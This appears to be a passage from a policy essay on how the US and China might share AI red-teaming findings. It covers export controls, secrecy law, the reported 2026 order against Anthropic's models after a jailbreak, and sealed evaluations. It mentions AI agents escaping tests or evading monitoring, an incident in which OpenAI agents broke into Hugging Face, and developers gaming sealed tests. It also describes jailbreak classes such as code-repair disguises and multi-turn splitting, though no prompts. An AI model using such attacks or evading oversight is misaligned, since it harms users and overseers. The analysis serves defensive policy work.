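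The US government has argued that the rules on Restricted Data apply even to private citizens who work from public sources. In 1979 it obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the argument. If an AI model assembled a workable nuclear weapon design from public material, the tester who recorded its answer might be holding Restricted Data.

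In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude could help someone build one. The agency's specialists worked in a top-secret computing environment because their questions, and their judgments about which answers were right, could reveal secrets.

Anthropic's engineers still needed to know what to block. The agency gave them a list of topics and technical details that distinguish a worrying conversation from a student's questions about reactors. The list was controlled but not classified, so engineers without clearances and other companies could use it. Anthropic used it to build a filter and announced the results in August 2025. In early tests, the filter caught about 95 per cent of the worrying conversations and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Those conversations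 were synthetic, so the figures are weak evidence of how the filter would perform against a determined expert. Anthropic did not publish the list or what Claude had managed to do in the secret tests.

This is a good example of sharing useful warnings despite secrecy rules by leaving out the most sensitive details, but it involved an American agency and an American company. The Act allows the government to share Restricted Data with another country only under a formal agreement. The United States has one covering weapons with Britain but not with China.

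### When a conversation counts as an export

Export law extends to information that private companies own. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Export* defines exports to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is known as a deemed export. BIS's *Release* covers release through both speech and writing. Explaining a controlled technique to a Chinese engineer in Washington can therefore require a licence, as can emailing it to Shanghai.

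Export laws define "technology" narrowly, as information needed to develop, produce or use a particular item. A jailbreak success rate would rarely meet that definition. When information does meet it, whether it needs a licence depends on the item, the country and the recipient.

Published information is exempt from export controls, and so is fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. An American can therefore post a jailbreak online, where Chinese intelligence can read it, without an export licence. Sending the same text privately to one Chinese official might require a licence if the text counted as controlled technology. A researcher who keeps an attack unpublished to protect the public also loses the exemption for published work. Export controls would not stop an American company from giving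 a Chinese developer the 95 published attacks on Qwen.

### Tools for breaking into computers

Since 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had specific rules for "intrusion software", meaning software that defeats a computer's defences so it can take or change data or run an outsider's instructions. The rules carry out a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states, not including China, that coordinate export controls.

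The strictest rules apply to tools for creating and delivering attacks. According to BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), software that generates, directs or delivers intrusion software is controlled, as is the technology for developing it. An unpublished exploit is not itself a controlled cybersecurity item, although a military one may fall under separate arms-export rules. A company could therefore face stricter rules for exporting a system that writes attacks than for exporting one finished attack, which fits the system's greater value to a rival.

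BIS makes exceptions for responding to a cyber incident and for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, so that they can resolve it. How these exceptions apply to the Chinese government depends on whether the exporter sends an explanation or a tool.

The intrusion-software controls don't cover an explanation sent for vulnerability disclosure. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) points out that this is true even if the recipient is a government. A tool, however, needs a licence or a licence exception. The relevant exception, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, excludes government recipients in a group of countries that includes China, even for vulnerability disclosure. National computer emergency teams in a few of these countries can still receive tools, but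 China's can't.

| What an American company sends | To a private Chinese developer | To a Chinese government agency |
|---|---|---|
| Published attacks or research | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |
| An unpublished explanation of an exploit, to get a flaw fixed | No licence under the intrusion rules | No licence under the intrusion rules, if the agency is responsible for the fix or for coordinating it |
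| A tool that generates or delivers exploits, to get a flaw fixed | Allowed under the exception | Licence needed |
| The same tool, as part of a general exchange | Licence usually needed | Licence needed |

Other rules can override these answers. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive even ordinary American technology. In January 2025 it added Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu. An American company might therefore need a licence to send Z.ai an unpublished attack that it could send to another Chinese developer without one.

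It can also be hard to tell who counts as the government. The definition includes government-run research institutions and anyone acting on a government's behalf, so Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-backed, might qualify. Chinese law requires private developers to report flaws within two days, but that alone probably doesn't make them government recipients. Even so, the exception doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool to break into systems without permission, so an American company's lawyers would have to consider where the report might go.

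American officials have much more freedom. BIS says exports by or on behalf of a US agency generally need no licence unless another restriction applies. Export law therefore mainly limits what companies can do on their own. A company engineer might be able to share more as part of an official delegation than at a private meeting.

### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export law to the use of a model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, and only a few trusted partners could use Mythos. Amazon researchers found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify software flaws, and their report reached the government.

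On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

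Anthropic later said that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. It said CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it still made the class of attack and the new filter's block rate public. It did not publish the prompt.

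The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order completely, including for deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Even after the order ended, Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations for a time while Anthropic worked with the government on widening access.

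Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends letters telling a single company that it needs a licence, for instance to ship chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. A ban covering every foreigner in the world, however, was unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the order departed from earlier guidance by treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code.

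No court decided who was right. Legion, a legal-technology company with developers in Canada, sued over the loss of Fable but dropped its claims in July (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The question matters for joint testing because, if using a model counts as an export, an American company might need a licence before letting a Chinese tester send questions to an unreleased model, even if the tester never received the model's parameters.

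In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on 19 November and removed the export classification for AI model weights, the parameters that training produces. The Biden administration had created that classification in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. On 1 December, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirmed the removal. By early December, both the June order and the specific control on weights were gone, but the department had not given up its claim that it could issue another order like June's.

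The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips that will go to a data centre selling large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than most tests of a finished model would need, so a shared testing facility could probably stay below it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the authority for all of the rule, because a bill that would give it power over remote access has not become law. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was tightening China's access to chips in the same month that he spoke of exchanging best practices for testing.

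### What Chinese law restricts

China's State Secrets Law gives officials broad discretion. The revised version, in force since May 2024, covers matters of national security and national interest in fields such as defence, diplomacy, the economy, and science and technology. The secrecy authorities settle disagreements about whether something is a state secret. The revision also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. A Chinese official who wanted to tell Washington how often a Chinese model had failed a government test would have to consider both categories.

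Chinese developers already run tests that produce such figures. Under a national standard published in 2025, providers of public chatbots should keep a bank of at least 500 questions that their models are meant to refuse, and check that the models refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample. The standard is public, so Chinese officials can discuss the method easily. Results for a particular model are more sensitive, especially if the developer has given them only to a regulator.

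China's Data Security Law of 2021 and related rules require a government security assessment before a company sends "important data" abroad. Since March 2024, companies have generally been able to assume their data is not "important" unless the authorities have told them it is or published a notice saying so. A summary of test results would probably pass. Full transcripts could be a problem if they contained real users' personal information or details of a power network.

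The same law forbids giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. The American testing centre, now called CAISI, belongs to the department that enforces export controls, though it is not itself a law-enforcement agency. A cautious Chinese developer would probably ask its government before answering CAISI's questions.

China also has a catalogue of technologies that companies can export only with a licence, or not at all. In 2020 the government added some AI technology for personalised recommendations and for interactive interfaces, including speech recognition. Neither entry obviously covers red-teaming, but a developer that wanted to share its testing software would still need to check it for listed technology.

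As in the United States, these rules restrict a company acting alone more than they restrict a government that has decided to cooperate, because Beijing can grant the approvals itself.

### A rate, a class and a prompt

Suppose a CAISI official has found a prompt that gets both an American and a Chinese model to write working attack code in 40 of 100 attempts by disguising the request as a software repair. She wants to tell a counterpart in a Chinese ministry the success rate, the type of disguise and the exact wording.

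Export law barely restricts sharing the rate, because the number contains no instructions for developing an attack. Another official might have classified it, perhaps because the armed forces use the American model. She must also consider the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential business information without legal authority. If the American developer gave CAISSI private access for the test, its model's failure rate might count as confidential. The rate for the Chinese model is easier to share if CAISSI used a publicly available download, and the centre has published such figures before.

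The same secrecy rules apply to the type of disguise. But Anthropic has already told the public that someone got past Fable's safeguards with a request to fix code, so she could repeat that much. A nuclear example would be harder, because even a general account of which questions drew out weapon-design information might show which details matter, and so reveal Restricted Data.

The wording raises the same concerns about secrecy and the company's confidentiality, and an export-law question that nobody has clearly answered. A prompt is ordinary text, so one that gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden question doesn't fit the definition of intrusion software well. Text that makes an agent follow an outsider's instructions fits better. BIS wrote its guidance in February 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

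If the wording did count as technology for developing intrusion software, whether the disclosure exception applied would depend on her counterpart's job. A regulator who would send the prompt to the Chinese developer so it could fix its model might qualify, but a diplomat collecting examples probably wouldn't. She might not need the exception herself, since US agencies can generally export without a licence, but an employee of the American developer who sent the prompt privately would have to rely on it. The attack code the model wrote would need a separate check. If it had military uses, the arms-export rules could apply, and the United States has an arms embargo on China.

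The Commerce Department could remove much of this doubt by publishing guidance on prompts before the two sides exchange any. Companies might still hesitate to rely on it, because the June order departed from advice on remote access that BIS first gave in 2009 and still had on its website.

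## Where could a workable line be drawn?

An official who may legally discuss a jailbreak with a Chinese counterpart still has to decide how much to say. Her government could limit which subjects she discusses, how much detail she gives and when she gives it. It could also let the other side benefit from a test without seeing the test itself.

### Limits by subject

The simplest limit is a list of permitted subjects. In the commentary for RAND, Elmgren suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and keep to subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. The two sides could compare NIST's framework for managing AI risks with one from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, or discuss how to set up and run a testing institute. The United States could also learn from China's experience with incident reporting. When Elmgren wrote in January 2025, all three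 of China's AI regulations required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing the idea.

A list like this is easy to enforce, because even a diplomat with no technical training can tell when a conversation has moved from incident reports to prompts. But it leaves out much of what makes testing knowledge useful. Learning how the US government organises risk management, for example, doesn't help a Chinese developer find faults in its own model.

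In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) offer a longer list of topics for talks between non-officials, such as academics and former officials. They chose topics that were unlikely to spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous AI systems (proliferation) or to reveal how capable a country's systems are when its government wants to keep that secret (unintended capabilities disclosure).

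Their list includes lessons from independent audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and red-teaming by outside experts. It also includes some technical safety methods that add little to a model's capabilities, such as ways to detect abnormal behavior. They would even let participants share technical details of tests for abilities that could help an AI system escape human oversight.

However, the subjects on this list are low-risk only if participants avoid non-public technical information. A discussion of lessons from red-teaming could easily end with someone describing a working attack. A detailed test of whether a model can escape oversight could include an automatic scorer, which a developer could use to train that ability into a model. Few governments would want a model that escapes their own control, but some might want an agent that can evade other people's monitoring. The list therefore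 needs a separate limit on technical detail.

The second harm, disclosing capabilities, can happen without anyone describing an attack. Guest and Williams point out that a participant might reveal secrets deliberately, to build trust, or accidentally, while explaining which research a country is funding. A rival could then attack a known weakness, or act more boldly because it was less uncertain about what it faced. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials support the talks partly because they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which Chinese officials would presumably want to hide.

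It is less clear whether such disclosure would make the two countries race faster. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which disclosure makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which it does so only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of getting the technology first. They also do not say how much safety is worth giving up to avoid either harm, so their list shows which subjects carry little risk but not whether cooperating on those alone is enough.

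Another approach is to start with subjects on which the two countries already agree. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in their original languages. They labelled passages by risk or policy and graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Both countries worried, for example, that AI systems are unreliable and that users learn too little about them.

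These findings can help diplomats choose a first topic, but they don't show how much detail would be safe to share. Two governments can agree that the public should know more about AI without wanting to show each other their failed tests. The evidence is also dated. Siddiqui and colleagues gathered the documents in April 2024, and the American ones included President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since withdrawn.

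In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The governments could then compare requirements, such as whether a developer has to test whether its system can help with cyberattacks, without explaining how any test works. This seems a good subject for officials, though, like Elmgren's list, it would rarely help an engineer fix anything.

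### Confidence-building measures

A more specialised list covers confidence-building measures for military uses of AI. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes these measures as steps that states take to build trust and avoid an accidental war, usually through openness, notification and monitoring. War on the Rocks (2026), a website on defence and foreign policy, argues that the US–China dialogue and its incident channel are best judged as such measures, because they don't restrain either country's AI development and have no means of verification or enforcement.

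The best-known example is the hotline the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In October 2016, President Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian cyber interference in the American election. Such a warning doesn't have to explain how to carry out an attack. If a government's test agent escaped, the government could likewise warn its rival that the agent might reach the rival's networks, and say which of the agent's actions were unauthorised, without describing how the agent got out.

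The main weakness of these measures is that either side can easily abandon them. War on the Rocks notes that in 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one such agreement, the Vienna Document. CNAS (2024) found that successful measures had been rare, though it saw promise in verifiable ones built on existing safety rules for ships and aircraft.

The American and Chinese militaries already hold regular talks about such rules. The talks stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two sides met again in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit. An incident channel for AI could also close during a political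 crisis, when the two governments would need it most.

These measures help prevent a war over a misunderstanding, but they would add little to an exchange about testing. They mostly concern how armed forces use AI, so they wouldn't help a developer understand why its model failed.

### One finding at six levels of detail

A limit on detail can apply to any subject. Suppose an American institute tests whether a model will help someone with dangerous laboratory work. It could describe its invented result to a Chinese counterpart at six levels, each adding to the one before:

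1. The risk: the institute tested whether the model would give dangerous laboratory advice.
2. The design and size: testers used 50 forbidden questions and made 20 attempts at each, and two experts marked the answers.
3. The class of failure and its rate: the testers spread each request over several messages that looked harmless on their own, and the model helped in 180 of the 1,000 attempts, or 18 per cent.
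4. The safeguard: a monitor that read the whole conversation, where the old one had checked each message separately, cut the rate to 3 per cent. It also blocked 2 per cent of harmless conversations.
5. The working input: the full text of the conversations that succeeded.
6. The tools and data: the software that wrote the conversations and drew out the model's best answers, together with the experts' questions, correct answers and marking scheme.

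The table gives a rough judgement of what each level would add for the recipient.

| Detail shared | For safety | For capability | For attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk | A little: a danger to consider | Almost nothing | Usually nothing, but the choice of risk may hint at a weakness |
| Design and size | A way to run a similar test and judge the result | Little, if it leaves out elicitation methods | Little |
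| Class and rate | A place to look and a sense of urgency | Little | Some: a skilled team may be able to rebuild the attack |
| Safeguard | A repair to try | Little for an outside filter, possibly more for a change to the model's training | Some: attackers learn what they have to evade |
| Working input | A way to reproduce the fault and check a repair | Little, unless it exposes hidden reasoning | A great deal until developers repair the affected models |
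| Tools and data | A way to find and measure many more faults | Potentially a great deal | A great deal, including specialist knowledge |

The most natural general limit would let states share safeguards but not the inputs that make an attack work. The recipient would learn what went wrong, how often, and what helped. Knight and Singer's rule is stricter, since it would withhold the specifics of what testers find, which might include the kind of failure and how often it occurs. But the American government has already published similar facts about Chinese models, so forbidding them in a private meeting would achieve little.

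The rate is much more useful when shared with the number of attempts, because a developer that received only the percentage could not tell how precise it was. A result of 18 per cent could come from 180 successes in 1,000 attempts or from 2 in 11. If the attempts are independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 16 to 21 per cent in the larger test, but 5 to 48 per cent in the smaller one.

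Sharing the safeguard partly makes up for withholding the attack. Without seeing the American test, the Chinese developer could add a monitor that reads whole conversations. But the developer would have trouble checking whether the monitor worked against the original attack, and unlike the Chinese members of Microsoft's programme, it would have no finished patch to rely on.

A limit on detail is also hard to apply consistently. The phrase "several messages that look harmless" describes a class of attack. If a tester adds the number of messages, their order and what each one did, the description gradually becomes a set of instructions, even though it never quotes a prompt.

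A government could test how much of an attack a draft gives away. It would ask some of its own red-teamers who hadn't seen the attack to break the same model within a day using the draft, while others of similar skill tried without it. If eight out of ten succeeded with the draft and two out of ten without it, the draft would be giving away most of the attack. If seven succeeded without it, the draft would add very little, and withholding it would not protect much. Groups of ten would give only a rough answer, but it would be better than an official's guess.

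Reviewers would also have to check every level for elicitation techniques. A test's design might include how the software managed the model's memory, as in the ARC-AGI-3 result, and that detail could be more useful to a rival than the attack itself.

### Scores without the test

The tools and data are the hardest things to share safely, but a rival might benefit from them without receiving them. Each country could submit a model to the other's sealed test and receive only the scores. A Chinese developer, for example, would learn how its model performed on America's best biology questions, while an American institute would keep the questions and the marking scheme.

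The obvious ways of doing this protect only one side. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets the institute send questions over the internet, the developer can record the questions. If it sends the model to the institute, the institute can copy it. A secure evaluation environment tries to protect both the test and the model by running them in a sealed part of a computer. In a typical design:

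1. Both sides inspect the testing program and agree on what it may release.
2. The computer runs the program in protected memory, which its operator cannot read.
3. The processor produces a digitally signed fingerprint of the program, so both sides can confirm that the agreed version is running.
4. The developer sends the model and the institute sends the test, both encrypted so that only the protected program can open them.
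5. The program runs the test, releases the scores and erases everything else.

The early demonstrations that Bucknall and colleagues cite suggest that test data can stay private, but they fall far short of showing that two rival governments could trust the same machine with a leading model and a dangerous biology test. Both governments would have to trust the chip's designer, who might have added a way to read the protected memory, as well as everyone who worked on the program. Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty with information barriers.

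Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could hide a backdoor in a jointly built verification system and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing such systems in the open and paying generous rewards for finding flaws. Open development would also help with a sealed test, since only the questions, the model and perhaps the elicitation tools need to be secret, though it wouldn't reveal a fault hidden in the chip.

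A developer could also submit a different model from the one it plans to release. The program could publish a fingerprint of the submitted model's parameters, which anyone could compare with a downloaded open-weight model. That check would not work for a model that people can use only over the internet, because outsiders can't see which parameters the company is running.

Marking errors are harder to catch when nobody can read the conversations. OpenAI's staff had to look at the answers to discover that its marking program was counting refusals as failures. The two sides could test the marking program on public questions first, although it might make different mistakes on the secret ones.

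### What the scores give away

Even a single number reveals something about a sealed test. If a test has n questions, each marked pass or fail, the total score can take n + 1 values, from zero to n. The most information it can reveal is

log₂(n + 1) bits

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For a test of 100 questions, this is about 6.7 bits. If the institute gives separate scores for ten subjects with ten questions each, the maximum rises to about 35 bits. A simple pass or fail for the whole test reveals at most one bit.

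Most of this information would be harmless, but a developer could design its submissions to learn something specific. Suppose it submits a model that refuses 60 of the 100 dangerous questions. The developer then changes the model to refuse everything about one toxin, leaves the rest of its behavior the same, and resubmits it. If the score rises to 68, at least eight questions must be about that toxin. The developer could repeat this for other subjects to work out what the American institute considers most dangerous.

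Repeated submissions can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose the developer makes 20 versions, each of which would refuse half of all such questions in the long run. On a test of 100 questions, each version's score would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100)). If the variations are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 59 per cent on average. The developer could report that version as an improvement even though it was no better than the others. On a test of dangerous ability, the same kind of selection would let the developer use the sealed test as a training aid.

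The institute could prevent much of this by allowing one submission for each planned release, replacing some questions each time, and reporting only a broad band such as "60 to 80 per cent". But if a repair raised the refusal rate from 62 to 78 per cent, the band would stay the same and the developer would not see the improvement. As a compromise, the institute could allow a second submission after a repair and report whether the score had risen by more than chance would explain.

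The two sides would also need to decide who receives the scores. If both do, each government learns from a test of dangerous abilities how capable the other's model is. If only the developer does, that information stays secret, but the other government gets no evidence that the model is safe.

The opposite arrangement is to share the test and withhold the results. *MAD problem*, a magazine article on AI and nuclear-style diplomacy, suggests that the two countries could agree on common measures of dangerous behaviour without sharing their findings. It cites Jeffrey Ding's warning that information used to monitor safety is hard to distinguish from information that matters for development. Withholding results would hide each country's capabilities, but neither country could tell whether the other had run the test, and both could train on it. This arrangement suits tests that would do little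 harm if models were trained on them, such as a test of whether a model refuses ordinary criminal requests, while sealed testing is better for dangerous biology and cyber questions.

### Waiting for a repair

A government could delay sharing a working attack input rather than withhold it for being too detailed. The American developer would repair its own model first, and the US government would then send the input to the Chinese developer.

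Someone has to decide when the repair is good enough. If an attack fails in every one of n independent runs after the repair, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is below

3 / n

when n is reasonably large. After 300 failures, the rate is therefore probably below 1 per cent. That may not be low enough. An attacker who can try 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt has a 1 per cent chance. The runs should also include reworded versions of the attack.

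A repair by one company may not be enough either. If the attack also works on models from three other American developers, the government would have to warn them and wait for their repairs. Each additional warning makes a leak more likely, and the Chinese developer would not hear about the fault until the slowest company had finished its repair.

A government would be much less willing than a software researcher to disclose an attack after 90 days if the flaw it exploits had not been repaired. But if the government could wait for a repair with no deadline, it could withhold the attack indefinitely by never declaring the repair finished. A reasonable compromise would be a fixed review after 90 days. Officials would have to decide again whether to withhold the attack, and record their reasons, but they would not have to share it.

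Waiting does less for elicitation tools, because no repair makes them safe to share.

### Attacks already in use

The argument for secrecy is much weaker if criminals start using an attack before anyone has fixed the flaw it exploits. Some attackers already have the input, and the Chinese developer may be the only one that can protect its users. Governments could make an exception and share the attack in such cases.

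Chinese experts have shown some interest in cooperating against shared threats. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says preventing misuse by non-state actors is perhaps the most promising area for the US-China dialogue, and would start with cyber and biological risks. American and Chinese specialists already discuss both in unofficial talks, according to the centre's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

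The planned incident channel could carry these warnings. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. That would cover an American agent that escaped from a test, but might not cover an attack by criminals on a Chinese model. The two governments would have to agree on a broader definition of an incident. Bucknall and colleagues recommend that any standard for reporting incidents specify what information goes to whom, and for what type and size of incident.

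A sensible exception would apply only if there was good evidence that a third party was using the attack, if it threatened users in both countries, and if the recipient could do something about it. The sender could then share the working input and the signs that someone had used it, but not the software that generated it. It might still withhold how it discovered the attackers, because that could reveal an intelligence source.

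Such an exception is open to abuse, because a government could blame criminals for an attack by its own hackers. The recipient might also suspect that the sender had invented the attack. These suspicions matter less if the recipient can confirm that the input works on its own model, but it would still have to take the sender's word about who was exploiting the fault.

### Who decides what to send

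A written rule would still leave many borderline cases, so much would depend on the people applying it. Universities and companies already have procedures for working with foreign partners. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics may have to check a partner's identity and military links, and check their own work against lists of export-controlled items. But these checks rarely cover the features of a particular technology. An officer could confirm that a Chinese engineer was not under sanctions but fail to notice that the test being shared included a valuable elicitation tool.

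An exchange about red-teaming therefore needs its own review before each meeting. The reviewers would read the exact text, slides and data the delegation planned to share. They would need to include at least one person who could distinguish a description of a class of attack from a working attack, someone who knew how far the affected models had been repaired, and specialists in biology or cyber operations when the subject required them. Intelligence officials could judge what the other side probably knew already. Companies should give evidence about their own models, but because they have commercial interests, a named official outside the companies should settle disagreements.

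Technical staff would also have to attend the meeting. Someone will eventually ask a question that the prepared text doesn't answer, and a diplomat may not realise that a helpful reply contains the missing step in an attack. The safest rule would be to answer only from the approved text and take other questions home to answer in writing. This would make the talks slow and stiff, but a week's delay would cause little harm unless an attack was already under way. For emergencies, the government could approve in advance a short form that contained no working input, which the duty officer could send immediately.

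Each side should keep a written record of exactly what it shared, with whom and when. The presidents' agreement on human involvement in military decisions shows the problem with relying on memory, since VOA reported that no written statement contained it. Records would also help officials respond if critics blamed the talks for a sudden Chinese advance, as others once blamed the nuclear laboratory exchanges.

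The agreement should also specify who may receive the information next. A working input might go only to the engineers responsible for the affected model, while a general warning could go to every developer in the country. The governments could promise not to pass either to their armed forces or intelligence services, but neither side could check such a promise, and China's reporting rules might require a developer to tell the state about the fault. Reviewers should therefore assume that the other country's military will eventually see anything they approve, and withhold any detail that would be too dangerous for it to have.

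### Which limits work together?

Most of these limits can be combined. A list of permitted subjects would keep the most sensitive fields off the agenda. On those subjects, officials could share information as specific as the class of failure, its rate and any safeguard outside the model. They could share a working input once the affected American models had passed their repair tests, or sooner if criminals were using it against both countries. They would not share elicitation tools or hazardous data, although a sealed test might one day let the other side benefit from them.

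In the laboratory example, the Chinese developer would learn at the first meeting that spreading a request over several messages had worked in 18 per cent of attempts, and that monitoring whole conversations had helped. After the American developer had tested its own fix, the government might approve sharing one or two of the original conversations. A committee like the one that controls access to the DNA screening data could decide which engineers received them. The software and the marking scheme would stay at the American institute.

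The limits can also conflict. A strict list of subjects might exclude biology, where a sealed test would be most valuable. Requiring a full review before every message would be too slow for an attack already in use, unless the exception had its own procedure.

Some findings, such as a new dangerous ability in an unreleased model, would be difficult under any combination. An early warning would give Chinese developers time to prepare safeguards, but it would also reveal what the American model could do and that such an ability was achievable. The American government could say that it now tests for the ability without saying whether any model has it, though an experienced listener might guess that one does.

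Deciding when to share attacks on open-weight models is also difficult, because old copies stay in use after a repaired version is released, so sharing never becomes entirely safe. Officials would have to estimate how many people still run the old version for legitimate work and whether they are likely to replace it.

The hardest case is a weakness that all leading models share and nobody knows how to repair. A repair might never come, and without one the government could not release the working input. Even a general description could help a skilled team find the attack, but if the government said nothing, companies in both countries might keep giving vulnerable agents access to banks, hospitals and power networks. The government could recommend precautions that don't depend on the model, such as limiting what an agent can do and requiring a person to approve its most dangerous actions. It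 could also give the failure rate without naming the class of attack, so that the other side knew how seriously to take the advice. If criminals discovered the same attack, the two governments could share its wording and block it, but that would stop only the versions they had already seen.

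## Would both sides accept and keep such limits?

Any limit on sharing attack details needs the consent of two governments that distrust each other's reasons for proposing it. Some Chinese commentators think the United States is secretive about AI safety to stay ahead, and some Americans think China wants to discuss testing to catch up. However, neither side has publicly asked the other for a collection of working attacks.

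### What Chinese experts ask for

In October 2026 the state-run newspaper Global Times published the bluntest Chinese case against withholding, an opinion article by the director of an institute on cyberspace governance at Fudan University. The author writes that the United States and the wider world may suffer greater harm if Washington tries to "seal off security knowledge behind competitive barriers", and argues that risks like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents exist whichever country's company made the model. The author also warns that Washington could use the language of arms control to write its present lead into international rules.

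The argument about shared danger is good because a fault in either country's models can hurt people in both. But the article attributes American secrecy to a wish for dominance and doesn't consider that a working attack can also do harm. It also objects to a US order removing DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies, but a government can refuse to use a rival's model and still warn the developer about its faults.

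The article proposes modest arrangements that would apply equally to both countries. They cover incident reporting, tests for agents that exceed their permissions, emergency communication, and human control over critical systems. Only the tests come close to the sensitive material, because they might include an automatic scorer.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has been more specific. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (May 2026), she supported joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), she proposed a technical working group that would meet regularly and could compare evaluation methods and what each country expects developers to test before release. Almost all of this would fit within a rule that allows general descriptions and failure rates. She also wants the governments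 to notify each other of AI vulnerabilities, which might require more detail, but she doesn't say how much.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan wants a reciprocal exchange that includes red-teaming. But China would not accept being brought into frameworks for risk assessment or technology review "defined unilaterally by the US", she writes in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She might therefore reject a limit on attack details that Washington had written alone, even if she agreed with its content. The two sides would do better to draft the limit together, or each publish a list of what it will withhold.

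### What Beijing would keep to itself

Chinese officials have said much less about what they would withhold. Xiao acknowledged in September that Beijing had not set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue. Later that month, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the dialogue rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. An American official can't tell from such general principles whether China would reveal how often its models fail.

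Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, thinks China is hesitant to offer the transparency that arms control requires. He points out that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. If Beijing takes the same view of AI, it would probably be most reluctant to reveal the measured abilities of its unreleased models, because they would show how far behind it is.

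China has already given up some secrecy by letting its companies release many open-weight models. American testers could run GLM-5.2 on their own servers without asking anyone in China. Beijing can still withhold what developers know from their own tests, how they trained a model, and how the safeguards on their online services work. Closed American models are harder for Chinese testers to test, because they can reach them only through the developer's service, if at all. A rule that let each country withhold faults in its own models would therefore protect American secrets better than Chinese ones.

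The United States could ask China to release fewer open-weight models, but MacCarthy and Schonander advise against raising this in the talks. China would see it as a disguised attempt to make its companies less competitive.

### The American sceptics

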